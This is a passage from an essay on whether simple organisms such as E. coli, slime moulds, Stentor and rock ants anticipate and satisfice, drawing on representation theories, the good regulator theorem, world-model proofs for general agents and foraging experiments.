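Kim Sterelny's standard, in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), is harder to meet. He puts detection systems at the simple end. These link one signal to one response, as when a cockroach runs from a puff of air. Other animals track the same thing through several signals, which helps when predators or prey are trying to deceive them. Some also have what Sterelny calls decoupled representations, which hold information without being tied to any one response. An antelope that knows where the waterhole is can go there when it is thirsty and keep away when it has smelled a lion. The protein that carries the signal to *E. coli*'s motors only makes them turn clockwise, so it is not decoupled. Pollon's point that simple organisms respond to several features at once doesn't change this, because an organism can combine many signals and still use the result for only one thing.

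The driver's map meets all three standards. The bacterium meets Millikan's, nearly meets Bickhard's and fails Sterelny's. Jaeger and colleagues seem to rely on something like Millikan's standard when they write that anticipation can go wrong, but on something closer to Sterelny's when they deny that the cell can have a wrong model. They could avoid this conflict by using "habit" for what the bacterium has and "model" for states that can be false. They would lose very little, because the thin sense of choice needs only the habit. Pollon similarly thinks theories of basic agency should neither require representations nor rule them out, because nobody yet knows which organisms have them.

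### Anticipation with no model

Daniel Dubois, who also worked on the mathematics of anticipation, called Rosen's kind of anticipation *weak* because it depends on a model's prediction. In *strong* anticipation, the system anticipates through its own dynamics. Nigel Stepp and Michael Turvey developed this idea in *On Strong Anticipation* (2010) and argued that a suitable coupling between an organism and its surroundings could produce the anticipation that others attribute to an internal model.

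Catching a ball is perhaps the easiest case to follow. The physicist Seville Chapman showed in 1968 how a fielder can reach the right place without working out where the ball will land. Suppose the ball stays in the air for F seconds and travels horizontally at speed u. Ignoring air resistance, its height after t seconds is (g/2) × t × (F − t), where g is now the acceleration due to gravity. Its horizontal distance from the landing place is u × (F − t). If the fielder is standing at the landing place, the tangent of the angle at which he looks up is the height divided by the distance:

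tangent of the angle = (g × t) / (2 × u)

The F − t cancels, so the tangent rises at a constant rate. If the fielder sees the rise speeding up, the ball will go over his head and he should run back. If the rise is slowing down, he should run forward. By keeping the rate constant, he arrives where the ball comes down without needing to represent that place. Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes later filmed fielders and found that they ran roughly this way. The rule works because gravity is the same for every ball, much as the bacterium's habit works because gradients extend farther than a single run.

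Stepp and Turvey drew on a stranger example, which the physicist Henning Voss published in 2000. It has two quantities, x and y. The rate at which x changes depends on its present value and on its own value T seconds ago:

x′(t) = −a × x(t) + f(x(t − T))

Here a is a positive constant and f can be any function, including one that makes x fluctuate chaotically. The other quantity, y, follows the same law but takes x's *present* value where x uses its old one:

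y′(t) = −a × y(t) + f(x(t))

To see what y does, write the equation for x as it will be T seconds from now. At that time, the "value T seconds ago" will be today's x(t):

x′(t + T) = −a × x(t + T) + f(x(t))

Now subtract this from the equation for y. The two f terms are identical and cancel. If D is the gap between y(t) and x(t + T), what remains is

D′ = −a × D

so D shrinks in proportion to e^(−a×t). With a equal to 1 per second, less than 1 per cent of the gap is left after five seconds. From then on, y is practically equal to what x will be T seconds later, however irregular x is.

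y can anticipate x because it responds at once to a value of x that x itself won't respond to for another T seconds. It can therefore predict only what x's own past has already determined. If something from outside pushes x, y can't show the effect in advance, because no value of x that y has received yet reflects the push.

It is less clear that this works without a model. The law for y contains the same a and the same f as the law for x, and the match has to be good. If x settles to a steady value and y's constant is 10 per cent too large, y will end up about 9 per cent too low. y's states also correspond to later states of x, which is almost exactly what Rosen required. Defenders of strong anticipation can fairly answer that y doesn't calculate anything and never runs faster than x, so it is not a simulation in the ordinary sense. Voss's example therefore seems to me better evidence that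 a model needn't calculate than that anticipation needs no model. The fielder is a stronger example of anticipation without a model, because his rule does not contain a copy of the ball's flight.

Voss also studied an arrangement in which x and y follow the same law without a delay, and y also receives a correction equal to K times the difference between x now and y T seconds ago. If y is T seconds ahead of x, the difference is zero and the correction disappears. But when x moves at a steady speed, the gap between y(t) and x(t + T) changes at −K times its value T seconds earlier, and it dies away only if K × T is less than about 1.57. With K equal to 2 per second, y can't keep a lead of more than about 0.8 seconds, because with a longer lead the corrections arrive so late that they make the error grow.

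### Must a good regulator contain a model?

In their 1970 paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved a narrower claim than the title states. If they had proved the title's claim, the bacterium would need a model simply because it regulates something.

In Conant and Ashby's account, a regulator observes the state of a system and responds, and the state and response together produce an outcome. The best regulators minimize the entropy of the outcomes, making them as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby showed that the simplest of these regulators always responds in the same way to the same state. For example, a heating system might use its high setting in cold weather, its low setting in mild weather and no heat in hot weather. Its settings correspond to the weather, and Conant and Ashby called this kind of correspondence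 a model, even if several states share a response.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the original theorem covers only regulators that aren't needlessly complicated, so it doesn't establish that every good regulator must be a model of its system. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) notes that the theorem also assumes that the regulator knows the system's full state and that the mappings are deterministic. The "model" can also be empty. If one heating setting kept the house at the same temperature in all weather, the simplest regulator would never change it, and its model of the weather would have only one state. Predictable outcomes needn't be good ones, since a heating system that always kept the house at 50 degrees would produce outcomes with the lowest possible entropy.

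In 1976, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published a stricter requirement from control engineering, the internal model principle. It applies to controllers that completely remove an error despite a lasting disturbance, and still do so if the details of the system change slightly. In the linear systems they studied, such a controller must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

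In the simplest case, integral feedback, the controller keeps a running total of the error. The total stays constant once the error is zero, so it can keep cancelling cold that is also constant. If the cold instead comes and goes with day and night, the controller must keep raising and lowering its output with no error to drive it. It must therefore contain an oscillator with a 24-hour period, which an engineer could reasonably call a model of the day.

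*E. coli*'s integral feedback models only a constant background concentration, so it carries no information about where food is or what swimming will lead to. The internal model principle also applies only to systems that remove the error completely. A heater whose power rises as the room gets colder can keep the room within half a degree of the target without containing a model of anything, and for many purposes that is good enough.

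Virgo and colleagues dropped the requirement that regulation be optimal or exact. In their theorem, an agent regulates if, from at least some starting points, it keeps itself and its surroundings within a set of acceptable states forever. Any acceptable state will do, as it would for Simon's satisficer. Suppose, for example, that a room warms by one degree per step when its heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. A thermostat switches the heater off at 21 degrees and on at 19.

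| Heater | Temperature now | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| On | 19 | 20, heater stays on |
| On | 20 | 21, heater goes off |
| Off | 21 | 20, heater stays off |
| Off | 20 | 19, heater comes on |

From any of these four states, the house stays between 19 and 21. An observer can attribute beliefs to the thermostat by reading down the table. When the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" that the house is at 19 or 20, and when it is off, that the house is at 20 or 21. These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. After one step of heating, a house that was at 19 or 20 must be at 20 or 21, and the sensor detects which. If it is 21, the heater goes off, and the thermostat now "believes" that the house is at 20 or 21. The sensor has just ruled out 20, but the theorem allows for an agent forgetting information.

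Virgo and colleagues proved that an observer can attribute a model to every regulator of the kind they consider, and that any system that fits such a description is a regulator. The attributed model is of the agent's surroundings, whether the agent controls the temperature of a room or of its own body. The proof covers deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, and they don't think it extends in any obvious way to systems that involve chance.

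The drawback is that the model depends partly on the observer, who decides where the agent ends, what counts as acceptable and which starting points to consider. Some of the resulting models are also trivial. A doorstop holds a door open but has no internal states that vary, so its one "belief" never changes. At the other extreme, Virgo and colleagues describe a detective whose beliefs change with every clue. Most organisms are probably somewhere in between, but the theorem provides no measure of where they fall.

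This helps Jaeger and colleagues less than it might seem to. They hold that organisms really have predictive models, and they reject Dennett's *as if* stance, whereas Virgo and colleagues work in a tradition that tries to make that stance mathematical. Virgo and colleagues insist that the patterns allowing such an interpretation are real properties of the system, but the thermostat and the doorstop have those patterns too.

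### Agents that can pursue many goals

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from perceiving and acting without internal representations. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) set out to test this mathematically by asking what an agent must have learned about its environment to achieve a wide range of goals there.

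The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability, and every state is reachable from every other. A world model is a set of estimates of those probabilities. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest one. When given a goal, the agent only has to achieve it with at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance of success, where δ limits its regret, meaning its shortfall from the best possible performance. If δ is 0.5, for example, it must succeed at least half as often as an ideal agent.

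The proof shows how an outsider could recover the probabilities by giving the agent goals and watching its first action. Suppose a lever opens a door 70 per cent of the time, but the outsider doesn't know this. The outsider asks the agent to commit to either plan A, which succeeds if the door opens *at most* r times in 20 pulls, or plan B, which succeeds if it opens *more than* r times. The outsider repeats this with different values of r. The last column shows what the agent must do if its δ is 0.5.

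| r | Chance that A succeeds | Chance that B succeeds | Agent must choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 23% | 77% | B |
| 13 | 39% | 61% | Either |
| 14 | 58% | 42% | Either |
| 15 | 76% | 24% | A |

An ideal agent switches from B to A at r = 14, which gives the lever's true probability, 14/20 = 0.7. The half-as-good agent may switch at 13, 14 or 15, so the outsider's estimate will be between 0.65 and 0.75. The outsider can build a model of the whole environment by repeating this for every action in every state.

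Richens and colleagues proved a general limit on the error. If P is the true probability of a transition, the estimate will be wrong by no more than

√( 2 × P × (1 − P) / ((n − 1) × (1 − δ)) )

For the lever, with δ at 0.5, the limit on the model's error is about 0.09 at a depth of 101 and 0.03 at a depth of 1,001. An agent that is competent at longer goals therefore needs a more accurate model, even if it often fails. Rare events are an exception. If a transition happens once in a thousand times, the limit at a depth of 101 is about 0.006, six times the transition's probability, so the agent may have learned almost nothing about it.

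The result doesn't hold for short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent's goals concern only what happens immediately after its next action, even a perfect agent needn't contain any information about the probabilities. To get sugar on the next press, a rat needs to know only which lever works more often, and that is the same lever whether the two work 90 and 80 per cent of the time or 9 and 8 per cent.

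Bounded regret is a good-enough standard, so the theorem applies to agents that fall well short of optimising. It measures success against the best possible result, whereas Simon's chooser has a fixed threshold, but this makes little difference for the choices in the proof. According to the table, an agent that accepts any plan with at least a 30 per cent chance of success must also choose B at 12 and A at 15, so its choices reveal as much as those of the half-as-good agent. If it accepts a 1 per cent chance, it could switch from B to A anywhere from 9 to 18, and the outsider learns only that the lever works between 45 and 90 per cent of the time. A satisficer that can handle many long goals therefore needs a world model too, though the model may be vaguer if the satisficer's aspiration level is low.

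Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a small average error, which shrank as the agents could handle deeper goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the method to work, although the evidence comes from one small artificial environment.

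Critics of representation can still object to the word "contain". Richens and colleagues proved that the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) encodes a model, but state that this doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. A vast printed table that listed the right first action for every goal would satisfy the theorem. Someone could work out from the table that the lever opens the door 70 per cent of the time, though no entry stands for the lever. By Sterelny's standard and the definition of representation used here, recoverable information counts as a representation only if it also guides the agent's behaviour by standing for the lever.

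Richens and Tom Everitt had already proved in 2024 that agents able to cope with changes in the environment itself must have learned an approximate *causal* model. This is a stronger requirement because, in a stable world, an agent might be able to pursue any goal by knowing that two things usually change together, without knowing which affects the other. It would need to know this if somebody interfered with one of them.

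### Replies from 2026

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and can see the full state of its environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both assumptions, but if the agent may choose at random, δ must be below 0.5. An agent that tosses a coin between A and B succeeds half the time whatever r is, since one of the plans must succeed. No agent can succeed more than 100% of the time, so the coin-tosser is at least half as good as the best agent, yet its choices give no information about the lever. An agent can therefore do this well in these tests without anything like a projection of consequences.

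Cifuentes also found that an outsider can recover the model using much simpler goals, each offering a choice between only two sequences of subgoals, whereas the earlier proof combined very many. For these goals, Cifuentes proved results for agents that don't act at random, and the error shrinks faster as the goals get deeper.

The theorem extends to agents that can't see everything, even if every state looks the same to them. Cifuentes calls this extension somewhat counterintuitive. Such an agent can achieve a goal without noticing, because the goals concern the real states rather than its observations. It can also do well by moving at random, since it will eventually reach the lever and the theorem sets no deadline. It only has to get the first choice between the plans right, which requires knowing the odds. If the goals concerned only the agent's observations, it could be optimal without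 knowing the underlying world. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if the agent were penalized for slowness.

Those conditions matter for organisms. Simon's imaginary forager can't wander indefinitely, because it starves if it doesn't find food within H moves. A bacterium's receptors respond only to what reaches them, and the cell never receives a goal defined by the water's true layout.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) addresses the gap between a model that somebody could recover and a state inside the agent. It argues that earlier work showed predictive internal states to be sufficient for acting well, but not necessary. It then proves that an agent with low average regret on certain families of tasks must have internal states that carry predictions. The proof turns each task into a bet between two outcomes, so an agent with low regret can rarely bet on the wrong one. This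 result is stronger than showing that a model could be recovered, but the tasks consist of predicting what actions will lead to, so it is less surprising that success at them requires predictions.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) describes an agent whose situation is closer to an animal's. The agent sees only its own history of observations and actions, and its input does not identify which of several possible environments it is in, so anything it knows about the environment must be in its memory. *E. coli* also has a memory, but it holds only one running average for each kind of signal and fades within half a minute.

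None of these proofs shows that the bacterium must have a world model. Nobody can give the cell a new goal, it can only keep running or tumble, and each tumble depends on what it sensed in the last few seconds. It closely resembles the short-sighted agent, which can perform perfectly without a model. The proofs don't rule out a model in the cell either, but showing that it has one would require evidence from its chemistry or behaviour beyond its competence at chemotaxis.

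Richens and colleagues suggest that an animal facing many different problems would need a world model if it had to succeed at new tasks of several steps on the first attempt, perhaps because failure would kill it. They think this could explain how imagination and causal reasoning arose, without appealing to social life or scarce food. This is speculation, since the theorem concerns what a competent agent must contain, not how evolution produces one. But it does identify a difference between such an animal and bacteria. A population of bacteria can lose most of its cells to a new danger and regrow from those whose habits happened to suit it, while a single antelope has to survive its own trip to the water.

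## Do simple organisms settle for good enough, and do they anticipate?

*E. coli* moves between the outside world and the intestines of mammals. When an animal swallows a cell, the cell's surroundings warm to 37°C at once, but oxygen runs low only later, further down the gut. The cell needs different proteins to live without oxygen, and making them takes time. Deans (2021), in *Biological Prescience*, uses delays of this kind to separate reactive from anticipatory processes. A reactive process starts when the change arrives, so it lags, while an anticipatory one starts at an earlier sign and can be ready in time. Experimenters can look for early responses in single cells without first deciding whether the cells contain models.

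### Preparing for what usually comes next

Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008), in *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, grew *E. coli* in tanks where they could control temperature and oxygen separately, and measured gene activity across the genome. When they warmed the cells from 25 to 37 degrees, the cells turned down their genes for using oxygen, even though oxygen stayed high. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match, the response to warming matched the response to losing oxygen at 0.39. The responses to ultraviolet light (−0.06) and osmotic stress (0.11) hardly matched it.

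Tagkopoulos and colleagues tested whether the chemistry of the cell alone links the responses to warming and low oxygen. They bred the bacteria in conditions that reversed the usual pattern, with oxygen rising 40 minutes after each warming and falling 40 minutes after each cooling. In fewer than a hundred generations, growth in the warm, oxygen-rich phase rose by more than 50 per cent. The link between the two responses also weakened. Sixteen minutes after warming, the match with the low-oxygen response was 0.53 in the original strain and 0.19 in the evolved one. After 44 minutes, it was 0.39 and 0.06.

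This rules out a fixed chemical tie, but it doesn't show that the link arose as a prediction. An accidental link would also have disappeared once it became harmful. The link also runs both ways, since a drop in oxygen switched on the genes that protect against heat, even though the heat comes first in nature. Tagkopoulos and colleagues suggest that the cell uses each sign to confirm the other, which sounds more like recognising a place than foreseeing an event.

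In the gut, *E. coli* meets the sugar lactose about three hours before another sugar, maltose, according to *Evolutionary ecology meets the antibiotic crisis*. Mitchell, Romano and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, looked for a one-way link between the two and found that lactose partly switched on the genes for digesting maltose, while maltose had no effect on the lactose genes. Mitchell (2009), in *Adaptive Environmental Conditioning*, the doctoral thesis behind the paper, reports that cells grew better on maltose if they had been on lactose first. Starting on other sugars gave no such benefit, and neither did the reverse order.

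Yeast gave a similar result. During winemaking, heat and alcohol come before a stage when the cells' own metabolism produces damaging forms of oxygen. Yeast survived these stresses better in that order than in reverse.

Early preparation helps only if the second event follows often enough. Suppose making maltose enzymes early slows a cell's growth by 1 per cent, but having them ready adds 5 per cent when maltose arrives. Preparing is then beneficial on average if maltose follows lactose more than one time in five. If maltose never follows, preparing only slows growth. Mitchell and colleagues tested strains of *E. coli* that another laboratory had grown on lactose without maltose for several months, and found that lactose no longer switched on the maltose genes. The Weizmann Institute's *It Pays to Plan Ahead* (2009) compares this with Pavlov's dogs, which stopped salivating at the bell once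 it no longer brought food. The bacteria, however, lost the response through natural selection rather than individual learning.

Creating a new link has proved harder than removing an old one. For three months, Mitchell exposed *E. coli* every day to one stimulus and then another, such as maltose followed by a heat shock. The bacteria became more resistant to heat, but exposure to maltose never came to prepare them for it. Mahilkar, Venkataraman and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Evolution of Anticipatory Regulation in Escherichia coli*, succeeded with a different pair. They moved three populations every 12 hours between the sugar rhamnose and paraquat, a weedkiller that damages cells through oxidation. After about 850 generations, cells that had just been on rhamnose grew faster in paraquat than cells from the same population that had not. Populations exposed to only rhamnose or only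 paraquat showed no such benefit. The effect appeared around generation 600, and different mutations seem to have produced it in different populations. However, the experiment used only three populations, and some of the differences starred in the paper met only a threshold of p < 0.15, much looser than the usual 0.05.

### How common is it?

These experimenters mostly chose pairs of events where they had reason to expect a link. Rai, Kim and Tagkopoulos (2022), in *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli*, searched more widely, among seven foods whose concentrations vary along the intestine. The cells' gene activity matched 67 per cent of the predictions based on anticipation. This is modest support, because guessing would get half of them right if each set of genes can only become more or less active. The map of where each food occurs along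 the intestine also rested on only a few studies.

The sugar galactose is plentiful at the front of the intestine, so it should prepare the cell for maltose as lactose does. Instead, it turned the maltose genes down. Rai and colleagues introduced random mutations throughout the genome and found mutants that responded in the predicted direction, so the cell could evolve this link. But the mutants they tested competed 12 to 20 per cent less well than the original strain, even when maltose arrived an hour after galactose. Rai and colleagues conclude that *E. coli* can form a positive or a negative anticipatory response, whichever is appropriate. The mutants' disadvantage explains well why the original strain lacks the link, but if turning genes up and turning them down both count as anticipation, it is hard to see what result would count against anticipation.

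*Indirect and suboptimal control of gene expression is widespread in bacteria* surveyed another bacterium, *Shewanella oneidensis*, and found almost no evidence of anticipation. It compared growth under 15 conditions and tested, for 203 ordered pairs of conditions, whether cells in one condition switched on genes that they would need only in the other. Two pairs passed the statistical test. In the stronger case, cells growing on amino acids switched on genes for growing on gelatin, probably because they can't tell amino acids from the protein fragments in gelatin. Few of the conditions may follow one another in the wild, so this isn't a fair test of anticipation there. But it is a useful warning that a gene can be active at the wrong time merely because the cell can't sense its surroundings precisely.

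The best cases satisfy a weak form of the thin definition. A cell on lactose makes enzymes for maltose because doing so tended to help its ancestors later. The benefit comes hours after the response, whereas in chemotaxis the cell responds to a change it has just sensed. It is less clear that the cell *selects* anything, because lactose triggers the whole response and nothing in the experiments suggests that the cell could have done otherwise.

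### A cell that keeps time

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with many nuclei, large enough to see without a microscope. Unlike *E. coli*, it can pick up a regularity within its own lifetime. In *Amoebae Anticipate Periodic Events* (2008), Tetsu Saigusa and colleagues let slime moulds crawl along a narrow lane in warm, damp air and exposed them to three short dry spells at regular intervals, typically of about an hour. The cells slowed down each time. The air then stayed damp, but many of the cells slowed down again when the next dry spell would have come. The effect faded after a few intervals, and a single dry spell hours later could bring it back.

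*Thinking of Oneself as Someone* describes this as interval timing, in which oscillations inside the cell encode the time left until the next dry spell. Saigusa and colleagues proposed a simpler mechanism, in which the cell contains many chemical oscillators with different periods. Dry spells an hour apart would synchronize the oscillators with periods near one hour. When the dry spells stopped, those oscillators would peak together an hour later, slowing the cell down, and then gradually drift out of sync. In 2009, Yuriy Pershin, Steven La Fontaine and Massimiliano Di Ventra reproduced the main behaviour with a simple electrical circuit containing a component whose resistance depends on its past voltage.

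The slime mould could still be anticipating, because a circuit made of simple parts can keep time. But the cell uses the timing only to slow down, so by Sterelny's standard it has no decoupled representation. The experiment also didn't test whether the early response benefits the organism, as Mitchell and colleagues did with bacteria. Slowing before a dry spell may reduce the slime mould's water loss, or it may have no benefit.

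A second species seems to behave similarly. *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus* reports that this amoeba, which has no network of tubes, slowed down before the next expected pulse of blue light. The light disturbed the cells, since the flow inside all of them slowed during exposure and in some it stopped, so it is important to distinguish a learned rhythm from the after-effects of the light. One way is to vary the interval between pulses. If the cells are keeping time, the point at which they slow down should shift with the interval.

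### One cell with several things to do

*Stentor roeselii* is a trumpet-shaped, single-celled pond organism that anchors itself to a surface and sweeps food into its mouth with a ring of tiny hairs. In the early 1900s, the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings squirted irritating powder at it and reported that it first bent away. If the powder kept coming, it reversed the beat of its hairs, then contracted into its tube, and finally let go and swam off. Many biologists came to doubt him after a 1967 replication failed, although that replication used a different species that spends more of its time swimming.

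Joseph Dexter, Sudhakaran Prabakaran and Jeremy Gunawardena (2019), in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, studied Jennings's species again, using tiny plastic beads. Individual cells varied widely and often skipped a step. Across all the cells, though, bending and reversing the hairs tended to come before contracting, and contracting before letting go. After each contraction, a cell was about as likely to let go as to contract again, whatever it had done before. At those odds, a cell that the beads keep hitting will contract twice on average, and about one cell in sixteen will contract five times or more.

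This is probably the nearest thing to Simon's procedure in any single cell. The cell tries less demanding responses before more demanding ones and, as Jennings described it, goes no further once the irritation stops. It doesn't compare bending with swimming away, and the order of the responses determines which one it ends with. If the cell stops whenever irritation falls below a certain strength, that threshold is something like an aspiration level. But a staged alarm system could do the same, and the fifty-fifty step provides no evidence that repeated failure makes the cell readier to leave. An experimenter could test for a threshold by varying the share of beads that bending removes, such as half or three quarters, and seeing at what share the cell stops escalating.

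Slime moulds choose food in a way that fits satisficing less well. They avoid light, so Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman (2011), in *Irrational Decision-Making in an Amoeboid Organism*, could offer them rich food in the light and poorer food in the dark, adjusted so that the cells chose each about equally often. When they added a third food, in the dark but poorer than either, the cells came to prefer the original dark option. A chooser that gives each option a fixed score wouldn't do this, because the third food doesn't change the other two scores. A satisficer with a fixed threshold wouldn't either, because it would reject the poor food and choose between the other two as before. The cell must value each option relative to the others on offer.

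Chris Reid and colleagues (2016), in *Decision-Making Without a Brain*, studied how a slime mould compares two options it can only discover by sampling. They placed a cell between two strips with food at intervals, one strip richer than the other. The cell extended along both strips and usually committed to the richer one. Of the rules the researchers fitted to its movements, the best fit was to exploit each strip in proportion to the food found there so far. This rule is more demanding than a reflex but less so than the optimal calculation, and it performed well.

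A slime mould can compare food sources without a dedicated part for comparing them. According to *Thoughts from the forest floor*, tubes near food soften and widen, growing at the expense of tubes farther away. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* describes how the foraging cell expands outward, then prunes the regions where it found nothing. The cell therefore has to divide one body between two strips of food. It keeps responding to differences between the strips even when both are good enough to live on, so the fact that the result falls short of the optimum is not enough to call it satisficing.

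### Ants that accept a nest

Experimenters have tested thresholds more directly in the rock ant *Temnothorax albipennis*. Its colonies, which often have about a hundred workers, live in crevices and move when their nest breaks. Scouts search alone, and a scout that accepts a site starts bringing others there. Colonies are good at picking the better of two nests, so biologists suspected that scouts visit both and compare them.

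In 2009, Elva Robinson and colleagues glued radio tags to the ants and gave colonies a poor nest close by and a good one nine times as far away. The colonies moved into the good nest. Many ants that had found the poor nest first went on to the good one, but hardly any went the other way. In *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* (2011), Robinson and colleagues showed that ants could do this without comparing the nests. In their model, each ant has its own threshold, and it recruits to a nest that meets the threshold or keeps searching if the nest doesn't. The model reproduced the results of three earlier studies.

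An example with invented numbers shows how this can work. Suppose searching ants find a poor nest nearby nine times out of ten and a good nest farther away the rest of the time, and that they accept the poor nest on 5 per cent of visits and the good one on 90 per cent. Each visit then leads to acceptance of the poor nest with probability 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, and of the good nest with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Twice as many ants settle on the good nest, although none of them has compared the two, and recruitment then increases its lead.

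Robinson and colleagues also had evidence against ants visiting several nests and picking the best, but they couldn't rule out that an ant compares each nest with the last one. Another 2011 study, by Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt, found that in a related species an inferior third nest changed the preferences of individual ants, much as the third food changed the slime mould's, but didn't affect whole colonies. A fixed threshold can't explain the change in individual ants' preferences.

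The colony doesn't always settle either. Anna Dornhaus and colleagues reported in 2004 that colonies in an undamaged nest will still move if they find a better one. Later work found that colonies search less when their present home is good. If the individual ant satisfices but the colony upgrades, we can't say that "the ants" do one or the other without specifying whether the ant or the colony is choosing.

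### The quarrel over foraging

Behavioural ecologists have traditionally explained an animal's choices by working out which ones would leave it the most offspring. *Decision-Making From the Animal Perspective* (2019) argues that models of this kind usually ignore how the animal carries out the decision. Animals also often failed to match the numerical predictions of optimal foraging theory, and researchers tended to respond by adding constraints to the model until it fitted. In *The Role of Satisficing in Foraging Theory* (1992), David Ward proposed testing satisficing alongside optimal foraging theory as a rival hypothesis.

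Peter Nonacs and Lawrence Dill (1993) replied in *Is Satisficing an Alternative to Optimal Foraging Theory?* that satisficing wasn't a real alternative. Their side has a strong argument. Unless researchers specify in advance how much is enough, any animal that survives can count as a satisficer. Where a threshold matters, as when a small bird needs a certain amount of fat to last the night, an optimality model can include it. Ward answered that a science needs more than one working hypothesis, which is true but doesn't help unless the hypotheses predict different things.

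They can, as a standard problem shows. A bird eating berries from a bush gets fewer each minute as the bush empties, and has to decide when to fly to the next one. According to Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem of 1976, the best time to leave is when the bush's yield per minute falls to the average for the whole trip, including the flight. If t minutes at a bush yield 100 × t / (t + 4) berries and the flight takes T minutes, the best stay is √(4 × T) minutes. A bird that instead always leaves after 50 berries stays 4 minutes, however long the flight is.

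| Flight between bushes | Best stay | Berries per minute with the best stay | Berries per minute when leaving after 50 | Share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2 minutes | 11.1 | 10.0 | 90% |
| 9 minutes | 6 minutes | 4.0 | 3.8 | 96% |
| 36 minutes | 12 minutes | 1.6 | 1.25 | 80% |

With a nine-minute flight, the satisficing bird gets 96 per cent of the maximum. A field worker who measured its intake would probably report that it forages almost optimally. That would describe the result correctly, but it would not show which rule the bird follows, because intake changes little around the best leaving time and many rules come close to the maximum. A poor result does not identify the rule either. With a 36-minute flight, the satisficing bird leaves after 4 minutes and gets 80 per cent of the maximum, and so would a bird that tried to optimise but believed the flight took only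 4 minutes.

Yohay Carmel and Yakov Ben-Haim (2005), in *Info-Gap Robust-Satisficing Model of Foraging Behavior*, tried to determine whether foragers settle for good enough, using existing field data on many species. In their model, a satisficing forager needs a certain amount of food, but its estimate of what other patches hold may be badly wrong. It therefore stays in its current patch for the length of time that allows the largest error in that estimate while still bringing in enough food.

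Suppose the bird is at a fresh bush with 30 minutes left and needs 100 berries. It estimates that the rest of the habitat yields 4 berries a minute, including flight time. If it leaves after 6 minutes, it has 60 berries and will reach 100 as long as the actual rate elsewhere is at least 1.67 berries a minute. If it leaves after 13 minutes, it has 76 berries and needs a rate of only 1.38, the lowest for any length of stay. But if its estimate was right, it ends up with about 144 berries by staying 13 minutes, compared with 156 by leaving after 6.

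This satisficer stays longer than the marginal value theorem predicts, and so do most real animals. Carmel and Ben-Haim concluded that a large majority of the studies favoured their model. But the theorem leaves out many factors besides uncertainty. Nonacs argued in 2001 that an optimiser would also stay longer if flying exposed it to predators or if its behaviour depended on how hungry it was. The data are therefore evidence against the marginal value theorem, but not against optimality models that include such factors.

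A bird that picks the length of stay with the *greatest* safety margin is optimising, just like a person who minimises the risk of bankruptcy. So even if the field data fitted this model perfectly, they would not show that animals satisfice in Simon's sense.

### What would separate them

An experimenter could distinguish the two birds in two ways. Lengthening the flight from 9 minutes to 36 would make the optimiser double its stay, but wouldn't affect the bird that leaves after 50 berries. Doubling the berries on every bush wouldn't change the best stay, because the bushes would empty in the same proportion. The optimiser would still stay for 6 minutes, while the other bird would have its 50 berries and leave after only 80 seconds.

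The difference would be less clear in real animals. A satisficer whose aspiration level rises in good times would gradually return to longer stays, so the experimenter should look at the first few visits after the change. An optimiser may also leave early because it is full. Foragers that carry food home, such as ants and bees, mostly avoid this problem, because one worker's stomach doesn't limit what the colony can use. To answer the objection that any animal can count as a satisficer after the fact, the experimenter also has to fix the threshold from one set of trials and use it to predict the results of another.

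### Is any chosen path optimal?

Simple organisms sometimes choose the best option available. Jaeger and colleagues say that the path an organism chooses is never optimal, which is false as a statement about results. A slime mould chooses the best option when it commits itself to the richer of two strips, as does an ant colony when it moves into the better of two nests. Audrey Dussutour and colleagues reported in 2010 that slime moulds offered foods of different composition spread themselves to take in about two parts protein to one part carbohydrate, close to the mixture on which they grew best.

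Jaeger and colleagues could answer that laboratories are small worlds. But in a large world nobody can show whether an organism took the best path, so we have no support for claiming that organisms always do so there or that they never do.

Their claim is more plausible if it concerns how organisms choose. *Decision-Making From the Animal Perspective* points out that the work of evaluating every action in every situation grows at least exponentially with the complexity of the surroundings, so an animal has to rely on shortcuts that are good enough most of the time. None of the organisms in these experiments seems to choose an option because it has worked out that it is the best. But satisficing is only one of several other ways to choose. The ant with a threshold rejects a nest that falls below it and keeps looking, while the slime mould feeds from both strips and increasingly favours the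 one that has yielded more food.

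## Do artificial agents choose in this sense?

Jaeger and colleagues hold that a bacterium swimming towards sugar is an agent and a draughts program is not, even though the program looks like the clearer case of acting because of likely consequences. The program lists the legal moves, works out what could follow from each, and plays one of them.

Jaeger and colleagues call machines "purely reactive", even those that simulate what will happen next, because somebody else always sets the task. They also argue that a system has no reason to act unless it can perish or at least suffer damage. An algorithm has nothing to lose, so something outside it has to start it. It also works in a small world, where its programmers have fixed the variables and rules in advance. An organism has to find out which features of a large world matter to it, and they think this problem never arises for an algorithm.

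### Cells and software

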